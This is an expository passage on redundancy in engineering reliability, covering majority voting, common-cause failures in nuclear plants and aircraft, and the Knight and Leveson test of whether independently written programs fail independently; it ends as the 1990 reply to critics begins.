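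The odds of a part or system working are its probability of working divided by its probability of failing. When the odds for each part improve by some factor, the odds for the system improve by at least the same factor. For example, raising each part's probability of working from 0.9 to 0.99 improves its odds elevenfold, from 9 to 99. The odds for a 2-out-of-3 system then improve nearly a hundredfold, from about 35 to about 3,350.

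Adding parts to a majority vote thus makes it more reliable if each part is usually right, and less reliable if each is usually wrong. If each part is right with probability 0.6, a majority is right with probability 0.648 among three parts, 0.753 among eleven and about 0.98 among 101. If each is right with probability 0.4, the figures are 0.352, 0.247 and about 0.02. At 0.5, adding parts makes no difference.

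The outcome of a large vote depends mainly on whether p, the probability that each part is right, is above or below k/n, the share of votes required. If p is 0.6, the correct answer will almost always get a simple majority but almost never get two thirds.

A k-out-of-n system separates good parts from bad ones more sharply than any other arrangement of n equal parts. Kaufmann and colleagues prove that its reliability curve meets that of any other arrangement at most once, apart from the two ends, and is the steeper of the two where they meet. *Crossing properties of reliability functions* (1992) gives a shorter proof.

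The average reliability of the parts is not always enough to determine the reliability of a voting system. Boland and Proschan (1982), in *The Reliability of k out of n Systems*, compare 3-out-of-4 systems with the same average reliability spread differently across the parts. Four parts with a reliability of 0.85 make a system with a reliability of about 0.890, while parts with 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 make one with 0.902. With poor parts, unequal reliabilities make the system worse. Four parts with 0.4 make a system with 0.179, while parts with 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 make one with 0.162.

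In their theorem, the turning point is (k − 1)/(n − 1), which is two thirds for a 3-out-of-4 system. If every part's reliability is above this level, spreading the reliabilities out while keeping their average never makes the system less reliable. If every part's reliability is below it, spreading them out in this way never makes the system more reliable. The theorem gives no general answer when some parts are above the level and others below.

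### Diminishing returns

A parallel system has no crossing point, so adding a part always helps if the parts can fail in only one way, but each added part helps less than the one before. The table extends the earlier example of three blocks with p = 0.9, or q = 0.1, to four parts. The fourth column gives the mean life if all the parts run from the start and fail at a constant rate λ. The last column adds a selector switch that works with probability 0.99.

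| Parts | Failure probability | Removed by the last part added | Mean life | Failure probability with an imperfect switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1/λ | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.5/λ | 0.0109 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 1.83/λ | 0.0020 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 2.08/λ | 0.0011 |

Suppose a failure costs a million pounds. The second part saves £90,000 per use on average, the third £9,000 and the fourth £900. If adding a part costs £5,000 per use, the third is worth buying but the fourth is not.

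However, each part in the table also divides the remaining failure probability by ten. For a designer who has to get from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵, the fifth part is as useful as the second was in getting from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻². Returns therefore diminish when measured by the number of failures avoided, but not when measured by the factor by which risk falls.

If the duplicated part belongs to a larger system, returns usually diminish on both measures. Kaufmann and colleagues give an example with three parts whose reliabilities are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5. The system works if the third part works or if the first two both do, so its reliability is 0.64. A second copy of the first part raises this to 0.724 and a third copy to 0.774. No number of copies can raise it above 0.85, because the second and third parts fail together with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. They prove that each further copy of a part adds no more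 reliability than the previous one in any system where repairs never do harm.

Mean life grows even more slowly. With n parts running, the first failure comes after 1/(nλ) on average, the next after another 1/((n − 1)λ), and so on until the last part has run alone for 1/λ. The fourth part therefore adds a quarter of one part's mean life, and it takes 83 parts to reach five times that mean life.

The gain is so small because the extra parts wear out before they are needed. A spare kept out of use, like a spare tyre or a hospital's emergency generator, may deteriorate little before then. If it does not deteriorate at all and the changeover never fails, each spare adds a full 1/λ. NASA cites an experimental self-repairing computer at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory that kept its spare units unpowered until a permanent fault appeared.

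The changeover needs a switch, and the last column of the table shows how an unreliable switch limits the benefit of redundancy. The system fails if the first part fails and either the switch or all the other parts fail too. With n parts, the probability of this is 0.1 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1ⁿ⁻¹), which never gets below 0.001. Adding a fourth part cuts the risk by a factor of ten if the switch is perfect, but by less than half with this switch.

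A voter with the same reliability as the switch, 0.99, would set a worse limit, because the system's chance of failure could not fall below 0.01. Every answer has to pass through the voter, while the switch matters only when the first part fails, which happens in a tenth of cases.

### Duplicating each part or the whole system

A designer with enough money for two of every part can build two complete systems or duplicate each part within one system. Kaufmann and colleagues compare the two options for a radar indicator with five parts in series, whose reliabilities over 100 hours are 0.96, 0.93, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. One indicator has a reliability of 0.455. Two complete indicators in parallel have a reliability of 0.703, and a single indicator with every part duplicated has a reliability of 0.874.

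The two designs contain the same ten parts. The design with two complete indicators fails if each indicator loses a different part, even though the eight working parts include at least one of each kind. Duplicating each part allows working parts from both sets to combine, much as mechanics repair one broken machine with parts from another.

The advantage of duplicating each part rather than the whole system grows with the number of parts in series. If each of n parts has a small failure probability q, a complete system fails with probability about nq, and two complete systems both fail with probability about n²q². If each part is duplicated instead, the system fails when both copies of any part fail, which has probability about nq². Duplicating the parts therefore leaves about 1/n the probability of failure that duplicating the system does, if failures are rare enough. Udwadia's *A Note on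 the Reliability of Redundant Systems* also finds that redundancy at the component level is better in general.

Small modules helped Lyons and Vanderkulk for the same reason, and with the same drawback. The comparison assumes that the connections between the copies are free and never fail. Two complete systems need only one changeover at the end, while duplicating every part may require a switch or a voter at every step.

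Giving every part the same number of copies can also be wasteful. In a series system, the next copy should go to the part where it produces the largest proportional gain in reliability. For the radar indicator, Kaufmann and colleagues reach a target of 0.98 with ten extra copies: one each for the two most reliable parts, two for the middle one and three each for the two least reliable. The first three copies raise the system's reliability from 0.455 to 0.785, while the last three raise it only from about 0.95 to 0.985. If the parts differ in price, they compare the gain in the logarithm of reliability per unit of cost.

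### Missed dangers and false alarms

Many safety systems can fail in two opposite ways. A trip system, which shuts down a plant when its sensors detect danger, can miss a real danger or shut down the plant for no reason. Each sensor and its electronics form a channel, and the system trips if at least k of its n channels signal danger.

One reliability curve gives the probabilities of both kinds of error in Moore and Shannon's relay networks, and the same method works for trip systems. Let h(p) be the probability that the system trips if each channel signals with probability p. Suppose each channel misses 1 per cent of dangers and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of safe periods. When there is danger, p is 0.99, so the system fails to trip with probability 1 − h(0.99). In a safe period, p is 0.01, so the system trips falsely with probability h(0.01).

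| Channels that must signal | Dangers missed | False trips in safe periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1-out-of-1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1-out-of-2 | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| 2-out-of-2 | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| 2-out-of-3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 2-out-of-4 | 0.0004% | 0.06% |
| 3-out-of-5 | 0.001% | 0.001% |

With two channels, a designer can reduce one error only by nearly doubling the other. The 1-out-of-2 curve lies above the diagonal, so the system trips more often than a single channel, both when it should and when it should not, while the 2-out-of-2 curve lies below the diagonal, so the system trips less often in both cases. A 2-out-of-3 vote needs one more channel and cuts both errors by a factor of more than thirty, because its curve is S-shaped and lies above the diagonal at 0.99 and below it at 0.01.

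For a fixed number of channels, raising k always means more missed dangers and fewer false trips. The best choice depends on how common dangers are and how bad each error is. If there are 10,000 safe periods for every danger, a 1-out-of-2 system will trip falsely about 199 times over those periods, and a 2-out-of-3 system about three times. The 2-out-of-3 system is also about 0.02 percentage points more likely to miss the danger. Leaving aside the price of the third channel, the 1-out-of-2 system is the better choice only if a missed danger is at least about a million times as bad as a false trip. If dangers were as common as safe periods, a missed danger would need to be only 99 times as bad.

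These figures assume that the channels err independently, both when there is danger and when there isn't. The assumption fails if one channel's miss makes a miss by another more likely. Frequent agreement among the channels is not enough to show whether this happens, since a real danger should set off all of them. Suppose that a tenth of each channel's misses come from causes that make all three miss, a share that engineers call the beta factor. The 2-out-of-3 system would then miss at least 0.1 per cent of dangers, more than three times the figure in the table, and adding more channels of the same kind would not bring the rate below that level.

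## Failures that reach several redundant parts at once, 1975 to 2011

In a common-cause failure, several redundant parts fail from one shared cause, such as a fire, a flood or the same maintenance mistake on every part. If engineers leave such causes out of a calculation, a plant with many backups can look thousands of times safer than it is. Nuclear engineers began to quantify the problem in 1975, the same year that a single fire disabled a reactor's emergency cooling.

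### The Browns Ferry fire and the Reactor Safety Study

On 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks where cables passed through a wall. The flame ignited the foam that sealed the gaps. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, and one reactor lost all its emergency core cooling systems. Operators used pumps meant for other jobs to keep the core covered with water, and it was not damaged.

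The cooling systems were meant to back each other up, but their cables ran close together. A correct block diagram would have shown the cable area in series with the whole parallel group of pumps. In 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began requiring plants to protect redundant cables from a single fire, for example with a three-hour fire barrier.

Zio (2025) uses the Browns Ferry fire in lecture slides as an example of a common-cause failure, and contrasts it with cascading failure, in which one part's failure puts more load on the others. His example of a cascade is the 2003 blackout in north-eastern North America. *Redundancy Killers* (1998) similarly distinguishes failures that cause one another from failures with a common outside cause. With both kinds, a second failure is more likely once there has been a first, but they need different remedies. Moving two pumps into separate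 rooms protects them from the same fire, but it doesn't help if one pump burns out whenever it has to do the work of both.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study in October 1975, seven months after the fire. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study, which estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, call the study the first guideline for modeling common-cause failures.

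Where Rasmussen's team suspected that failures were related but had no data, they calculated lower and upper bounds on the probability of joint failure and took the geometric mean, the square root of the bounds' product. Suppose that two pumps each fail with probability 0.01. If they fail independently, both fail with probability 0.0001, the lower bound. If one never fails without the other, both fail with probability 0.01, the upper bound. The geometric mean is 0.001.

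This is a guess about how related the failures are, and the guess matters more as redundancy increases. With three such pumps, the bounds are 0.000001 and 0.01, so the answer could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction.

The commission later asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group reported in 1978 that the general method was sound and deserved wider use. But it could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, and it believed the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. One reason it gave was that the study could not quantify common-cause failures. In January 1979, the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

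### The beta factor

In 1975 Karl Fleming, an engineer at General Atomic, proposed a method that needs only one extra number, the beta factor β, which engineers can estimate from failure records. It is the share of a part's failure probability q that comes from causes that also make all its redundant partners fail. The part therefore fails from a shared cause with probability βq and from a cause of its own with probability (1 − β)q.

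A parallel pair fails if a shared cause strikes or if both parts fail separately. For small probabilities,

failure probability of the pair ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)².

If q is 0.01 and β is 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.009², or 0.000081. The pair fails with a probability of about 0.00108, nearly eleven times the 0.0001 that the independence formula gives. Failures that hit both parts at once make up only a tenth of each part's failures, but they account for over 90 per cent of the pair's.

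A third part changes the second term to 0.009³, which is less than one in a million, and leaves the first term as it was. The system's failure probability falls only from 0.00108 to about 0.0010. With n parts it is

βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ, approximately.

As n grows, the second term approaches zero, so the system's failure probability falls toward βq but never below it. Redundancy can therefore make the failure probability lower than a single part's by a factor of at most 1/β, which is ten in this example. When parts fail independently, each added part also prevents fewer failures than the last, but enough parts can bring the system's failure probability as close to zero as the designer likes.

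Once a system has two parts, reducing β is usually more useful than adding a third part. If separate rooms or different designs halved β to 0.05, the pair would fail with probability 0.00059. Halving q instead, so that each part failed half as often from every kind of cause, would give 0.00052 with β still at 0.1.

Shared causes matter most when the parts are reliable. Two reliable parts rarely fail together by coincidence, so when both fail, the cause is probably shared. With β at 0.1, shared causes account for most of a pair's failures whenever q is below about 0.12.

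The beta factor is a ratio, so a high value does not necessarily mean a part is dangerous. If better maintenance halved the failures that affect one part alone but left the shared ones unchanged, β in the example would rise from 0.1 to about 0.18, even though the pair would be slightly safer.

The model's main simplification is that a shared cause always disables every part in the group, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* notes. A miscalibration, for example, might affect only two sensors out of four. Analysts with enough data use models that have separate figures for failures of two, three or more parts.

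### Measured values from American reactors

Idaho National Laboratory keeps a database of common-cause failures at American nuclear plants for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Ma and Kvarfordt (2022) used it in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* to estimate alpha factors, the shares of failure events that disable a given number of parts in a group. In groups of two, both parts failed in 4.07 per cent of events in the data from 1991 to 2005, and in 2.05 per cent in the data from 1997 to 2015.

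These shares are lower than the corresponding beta factors because an event that disables both parts counts as one event but two failures, one for each part. Of 1,000 events, 20.5 would disable both parts and 979.5 would disable only one, about 490 for each part. Each part would therefore fail about 510 times, and in 20.5 of those cases its partner would fail too. β is therefore about 0.04, compared with about 0.08 in the older data.

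In the same source, a single event disabled all the parts in an average of 0.47 per cent of cases for groups of three and 0.25 per cent for groups of four. The last column of the table applies these averages to parallel systems whose parts each have a failure probability of 0.01.

| Parts in parallel | If independent | Beta factor of 0.1 | American averages, 1997–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
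| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 | 0.00049 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00100 | 0.00014 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00100 | 0.00010 |

In the American figures, the risk falls further than the beta model predicts, because some shared causes disable two parts but not the third. Adding a third part therefore cuts the risk by a factor of about 3.5, compared with the model's 7 per cent reduction and the factor of 100 that independence would give. Adding a fourth cuts it by less than one third.

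These averages cover types of equipment that differ widely. In the data for 2006 to 2020, travelling screens, the moving filters that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water, had the highest share. When extreme conditions blocked at least one of a pair of screens, both were blocked in an estimated 15 per cent of events, or a β of about 0.27. The screens at an intake filter the same water, so they tend to meet the same debris. For motor-driven pumps that failed to start, the share was 1.1 per cent, or a β of about 0.02.

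The likelihood that redundant parts fail together also depends on the cause. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the general estimates for failures from environmental causes are two to three times the overall average, while those for faults inside a component are about half the average. An analyst who knows why one pump has failed can therefore better judge whether the other will still work.

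Common-cause failures have also become less frequent. The database lists about 33 a year for 1997 to 2001 and about three a year for 2017 to 2020. Most of these were partial failures, in which some parts were only degraded or the shared cause was uncertain. Complete failures of a whole group fell from five a year to one every two years.

This decline makes the estimates harder to update. For example, only five American reactors have more than one turbine-driven auxiliary feedwater pump, and from 2006 to 2020 these pumps had no common-cause failures and at most one independent failure. Their estimated alpha factors are therefore nearly the same as the average for all equipment. Ma and colleagues warn that analysts may have to develop new methods because there are so few failures. They planned the next update for 2026, with data from 2011 to 2025.

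### The three hydraulic systems of United 232

On 19 July 1989, the fan disk of a McDonnell Douglas DC-10's tail engine broke apart during a flight from Denver to Chicago. The two wing engines kept running, but the rudder, elevators and ailerons all depended on hydraulic pressure. The DC-10 had three hydraulic systems, any one of which could keep it controllable, but fragments from the engine disabled all three.

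Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, reports that the manufacturer gave each hydraulic system its own redundant pumps, reservoirs of fluid and power sources of different designs. The aviation industry considered a triple failure impossible, so pilots had no training for it.

All three systems had to reach the controls in the tail, so their pipes all ran close to the tail engine. The crew steered by varying the thrust of the two wing engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, where the aircraft broke up on landing. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived.

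The US National Transportation Safety Board traced the engine failure to a fatigue crack that had grown from a flaw in the disk's metal, and concluded that United's inspectors had missed the crack. After the accident, the manufacturer lowered β without adding a fourth hydraulic system, by fitting one of the existing systems with a shut-off valve so that damage in the tail could not drain all of that system's fluid.

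Suppose each hydraulic system fails on its own in one flight out of a thousand. If the three are independent, they all fail in one flight out of a billion. But if engine fragments cut all three in one flight out of ten million, a triple failure is about 100 times as likely as it would be from independent failures alone. The smaller the product of the separate probabilities, the rarer a shared cause can be and still be more likely than a coincidence of independent failures.

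### The emergency generators at Fukushima Daiichi

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had six reactors and thirteen emergency diesel generators. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid. The generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site and left only one of the thirteen supplying power. The cores of three reactors melted over the following days.

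Most of the generators were in basements and relied on seawater pumps for cooling, so the flood could stop them directly or by disabling their pumps. The plant also had three air-cooled generators. Two of these were at ground level and stayed dry, but they were useless because the flood had reached the electrical panels that distributed their power. The third, at reactor 6, still had a working panel and supplied reactors 5 and 6, whose cores did not melt.

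Some of the generators were air-cooled, so they did not depend on the seawater pumps. But the panels in series with them were exposed to the same water. An engineer who compared only the generators would have overestimated how independent the power supplies were.

The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres. The ground around reactors 1 to 4 was 10 metres above sea level, but the company had not strengthened the plant's defences by 2011. A commission of the Japanese parliament called the disaster man-made because the company and its regulators had failed to take such precautions.

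The American failure data would have been little help in estimating this risk, because the database collects common-cause failures separately for each reactor and the tsunami disabled generators at all six. Ma and colleagues report that Idaho National Laboratory plans a limited study of failures that affect several reactors on one site. Analysts generally expect equipment failures to be less closely linked between reactors than within one, which is reasonable for a wrongly adjusted valve but not for a flood that covers the whole site.

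### The Swiss cheese model

The British psychologist James Reason developed the best-known picture of layered protection in the 1990s. In his Swiss cheese model, each layer is a slice of cheese and its weaknesses are holes. An accident happens when holes in all the slices line up and let a hazard through. Some holes come from mistakes by the people on duty. Others are what Reason called latent conditions, such as poor designs or understaffing, which may exist for years before anyone notices them.

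In a block diagram, the slices would be in parallel, because one intact slice is enough to stop the accident. The picture does not give the probability that the holes line up.

Critics object that in real organisations the holes move and affect one another. Reason had partly anticipated this in 2000, when he wrote that the holes continually open, close and change position. Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities gives too low a figure if the holes tend to open at the same times, but not merely because they move.

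Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this argument in 2011 about the chemical plant at Bhopal in India, where a gas leak killed thousands of people in 1984. Several devices should have prevented or limited the leak, but the refrigeration unit was off, the scrubber meant to neutralise the gas was not working properly, and the flare tower meant to burn it was out of service. An analyst who treated these failures as independent would have found the combination extremely unlikely. Leveson pointed out that the failures were connected, because the plant was losing money and its managers had been cutting back on safety.

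Pressure of this kind differs from the shared causes in the beta model because it only makes each layer more likely to fail. Suppose that an organisation is under severe pressure a tenth of the time, and that each of four layers then fails with probability 0.5. The rest of the time, each fails with probability 0.056, so the overall average is still 0.1. The layers are independent within each period. All four fail together with probability

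0.1 × 0.5⁴ + 0.9 × 0.056⁴ ≈ 0.0063,

which is about 63 times the 0.0001 for fully independent layers. Almost all of this comes from the bad periods. A fifth layer of the same kind would roughly halve the risk, whereas with full independence it would divide it by ten. There is no fixed floor in this example, but each new layer helps only as much as it would in a bad period.

### Perrow and the cost of complexity

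The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity allows small failures to combine in ways that nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that trouble spreads faster than people can understand it. His leading example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, where several minor faults and misleading instruments led operators to cut back the cooling water that the core needed.

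Redundancy can make both properties worse. Extra parts create new connections, and the system needs sensors and switches to detect a failure and bring in the backup. As Downer explains, making those devices redundant would require further devices to manage them, so the designer must eventually rely on a part that has to work. In a voting system, that part is the final voter.

Safety equipment can also cause accidents. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added as a late safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Downer cites the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan, who reports that some false signals from safety devices and backups in American missile-warning systems nearly started nuclear wars.

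A made-up aircraft in Downer's paper shows how an added part can do more harm than good even when failures are independent. Each engine fails on a flight with probability 0.1, and a tenth of those failures are explosions that destroy the aircraft. Any one working engine can keep it flying. The aircraft is therefore safe if no engine explodes and at least one keeps running:

reliability = 0.99ⁿ − 0.09ⁿ.

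The engines are in parallel for ordinary failures and in series for explosions, like the row of valves that could stick open or shut. The probability of losing the aircraft is 0.1 with one engine, 0.028 with two, 0.030 with three and 0.039 with four.

Downer reports that Boeing used the same reasoning, with much lower probabilities, when it argued that its 777 was safer with two engines than with four. Manufacturers can also try to stop one failure from spreading. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires that casings can contain broken fan blades and that engines on the same wing are separated. Britain's nuclear regulator similarly demands complete separation between the systems that control a reactor and those that protect it, according to Risktec's *2020 Vision*.

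Designers therefore have to weigh the benefit of each backup against the complexity it adds. Yellman (2006) made this argument in *Redundancy in Designs*, a response to an article by Sagan that he thought had exaggerated the pitfalls of redundancy. Other researchers studied organisations with good safety records, such as aircraft carrier crews, and found that redundancy was one of their main strategies. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) replied in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that conclusions from this research are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

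### Sagan's guards

People can change their behaviour when they know they have a backup. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many American experts called for more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards could make the sites less secure because of common-mode error, shirking and overcompensation.

A common-mode error is a single fault that makes all the components fail. In a guard force, it could be an insider who helps the attackers. If each guard has a 0.1 per cent chance of being an insider, the chance of at least one insider is about 0.5 per cent in a force of five and 2 per cent in a force of twenty. If one insider can defeat the whole force, the guards are in series with respect to loyalty, and hiring more of them increases this risk.

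Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, questioned whether one insider would be decisive. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers could be, but one among twenty probably would not. A larger force may be more likely to include an insider and still be better able to cope with one, partly because it can make sure that nobody is alone at a critical post.

Shirking occurs when people put in less effort because they expect others to do the job. In Sagan's model, a single guard has a 75 per cent chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's individual chance. Bunn thought it more plausible that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by a proportion of what remains. The table shows how much this changes the result, assuming the guards succeed or fail independently and one success is enough.

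| Guards | Each new guard subtracts 15 points | Each new guard multiplies by 0.85 | Each new guard multiplies by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

All three columns assume some shirking, but they support very different decisions. In the first, adding a third guard does harm, and six guards are useless. In the last, every guard helps, though the sixth helps very little. Many sites have large guard forces, which is some evidence against the first column, since experienced security managers presumably would not pay for guards who made no difference.

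Extra guards could even make each other more effective. Bunn cites interviews in which guards at some American plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned. With more colleagues, they might stay and fight. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* reports a more basic objection from the nuclear engineer George Apostolakis, who doubted that additional guards are redundant at all, because one guard may not be able to do the whole job. If stopping an attack takes at least three guards, the force is a 3-out-of-n system, and only guards beyond the third are backups.

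Overcompensation means taking more risks because a backup makes people feel safe. Suppose a plant replaces one pump with two independent ones, each with a failure probability of 0.01. The chance of losing all pumping falls from 0.01 to 0.0001. If the staff then neglect maintenance until each pump fails with probability 0.1, the chance of losing all pumping rises to 0.01, the same as with the original single pump.

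Downer sees the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 as an example. NASA knew that the rubber O-rings sealing the joints of the booster rockets had problems, but it was reassured by the backup ring in each joint. On the morning of the launch, both rings in one joint were cold and stiff, and hot gas escaped past them. The backup ring had the same weakness as the first, and having it made NASA more willing to accept that weakness.

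There is little direct evidence on how strong these effects are among guards. Ghaffarzadegan built a computer simulation in which insiders made a growing guard force less effective and shirking worsened the problem. Overcompensation did not reduce security by itself, but it left the system more vulnerable to insiders. The simulation shows that Sagan's mechanisms are consistent with each other, but its results depend on equations that Ghaffarzadegan chose without data from real sites. Bunn suggested collecting such data from mock attacks, which American nuclear plants already stage. But these would probably understate shirking, because the guards know they are being tested.

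### Downer on showing independence

Downer, a sociologist of technology, mainly asks how regulators can know that redundant parts are independent. The FAA requires safety-critical systems on airliners to fail no more than once in a billion hours, and no manufacturer can test a system long enough to show this. Redundancy seems to solve the problem, because engineers can test each part to a more modest standard and multiply the failure probabilities.

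For example, showing that a part fails only once in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 failure-free uses. Two such parts would fail together once in 100 million uses if their failures were independent. Engineers would have to test the pair about 300 million times to confirm that figure directly. Multiplying the two failure rates avoids nearly all of this testing, but only by assuming independence.

A shorter test can't establish that the parts fail independently either. If 1% of each part's failures also disable the other (β = 0.01), the pair fails about once in a million uses, a hundred times the calculated rate. Yet 30,000 trials of the pair, which can show that each part is good enough, would probably end without a joint failure at either rate, so they can't show whether the pair meets its target.

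Engineers therefore rely on arguments about design. They separate the parts physically, or build them differently in the hope that they will have different weaknesses. Downer accepts that both methods improve safety but denies that either proves the parts will fail independently. Two parts can differ in only a limited number of ways, and someone has to decide which differences matter. Designers with similar training may also arrive at similar solutions, a possibility researchers have tested by having separate teams write programs for the same task.

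Different designs can still rest on the same assumptions about their environment. Downer gives the example of a 20-pound swan, which could damage any engine built to withstand birds of up to 4 pounds. In June 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines when it flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean. The engines restarted once the plane had descended out of the ash cloud. The industry had considered the loss of all four engines so unlikely that it trained pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault.

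The standard for physical separation is also open to interpretation. When Boeing sought approval for the 747-400, American and European regulators had identically worded rules on keeping redundant wiring apart, but the Europeans read them more strictly, and Boeing had to redesign the wiring late in the process.

Maintenance can create dependencies between redundant parts that the design drawings don't show. Investigators of a multiple engine failure on a Lockheed L-1011 found that the same staff had checked all three engines and left the oil seals off each one. Airlines that want to fly twin-engined aircraft on long ocean routes must now have different people do the same maintenance job on the two engines. This removes one shared cause of failure, but both people could still make the same mistake if they follow the same faulty manual.

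The safety record of airliners is the best evidence against pessimism about redundancy. Airliners depend on redundancy throughout, and Downer acknowledges that they generally turn out to be as safe as regulators predict. Common-cause failures do happen on aircraft, but evidently rarely enough for the industry to have a very low accident rate.

Downer doubts that those predictions owe much to the calculations. Regulators have detailed records of how earlier aircraft performed, and they require new designs to stay close to old ones. They can therefore expect a new airliner to be about as safe as its predecessors without knowing exactly how independent its parts are. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer 2016) argues that regulators have this kind of knowledge for jetliners but not for nuclear reactors. Most complex technologies have less operating experience than civil aircraft, so their regulators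 have to rely more directly on calculations that assume some independence.

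## Whether independently written programs fail independently, 1985 to 1996

Software doesn't wear out, so a program usually fails because of a mistake its programmers made, and it will normally fail again whenever it gets the same input. If three computers run identical copies of the program, all three give the same wrong answer, and a majority vote among them won't detect the mistake. Redundancy can protect against programming mistakes only if the programs differ.

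### N-version programming

In N-version programming, N teams write programs to the same specification without consulting each other. The programs run on the same inputs, and a voter takes the majority output. The method dates from the late 1970s. It costs roughly N times as much as writing one program, so it has been used mostly in safety-critical engineering. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports new experiments now that language models write programs cheaply.

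The leading advocate was Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). He hoped that teams working separately would rarely make mistakes that cause similar errors on the same input, and he called this the "fundamental conjecture" of the approach. Others went further and assumed that the versions would fail independently in the statistical sense. If so, a majority vote among three versions that each fail on one input in a thousand would fail on only about three inputs in a million.

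Advocates also expected to save on testing. Testers could run two versions on the same huge number of inputs and treat agreement as a sign that both were right. Advocates thought each version could be less reliable than a program used alone would have to be. One proposal was to order the programs by mail from hobbyists.

By the mid-1980s, some systems already in service used two programs. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. In the Gothenburg area, railway signals turned red if two programs disagreed. Like two shutdown valves on one pipe, the programs were in parallel for safety and in series for keeping the service running.

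### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson, then at the University of California, Irvine, tested independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Earlier researchers had either assumed independence or found shared faults in studies that weren't designed to test it.

The task came from an aerospace company. A program receives simulated radar echoes as points on a plane and determines whether to launch an interceptor missile. It checks fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and combines them by rules given in the input. Each test case produces 241 yes-or-no results. Knight and Leveson counted a failure if any of these was wrong or the program crashed.

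Students wrote 27 versions in Pascal, nine at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine. They all worked from a specification that the researchers had improved after problems in an earlier experiment. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and answered questions by email to avoid giving hints in conversation. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out the same faults from all of them.

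The researchers ran the 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. They estimated that a real system would take about twenty years to encounter a million such inputs if an unusual radar event occurred every ten minutes.

Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. The worst failed 9,656 times. The average failure probability was 0.0007.

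Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. Some coincidences would happen even if the versions failed independently. The probability that at least two fail on a given input is 1 minus the probability that none fails, minus the probability that exactly one does. With the versions' measured failure rates, this comes to about 126 coincidences in a million inputs. Dividing the excess by the standard deviation of the count, which is about √126, gives the test statistic:

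z = (1,255 − 126) / √126 ≈ 100.

Knight and Leveson report 100.51. Anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

The larger coincidences are even harder to explain by chance. At least three versions failed together on 704 inputs, but if the versions failed independently, we would expect fewer than one such input in the million. Eight versions failed together on two inputs.

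Programs written at different universities also failed on the same inputs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on every one of those inputs. Version 20 failed only 936 times in total, so if the two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same input.

The programs contained 45 faults, and about half of these involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact arithmetic but can give a different answer when a computer rounds its numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing whether the angle at one of them was zero, and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

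Knight and Leveson stressed that they had tested only one application, with small programs. They concluded that N-version systems may be less reliable than they would be if their versions failed independently, but did not claim that the method does not work.

### The critics and the 1990 reply

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticised the experiment for several years. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered the objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

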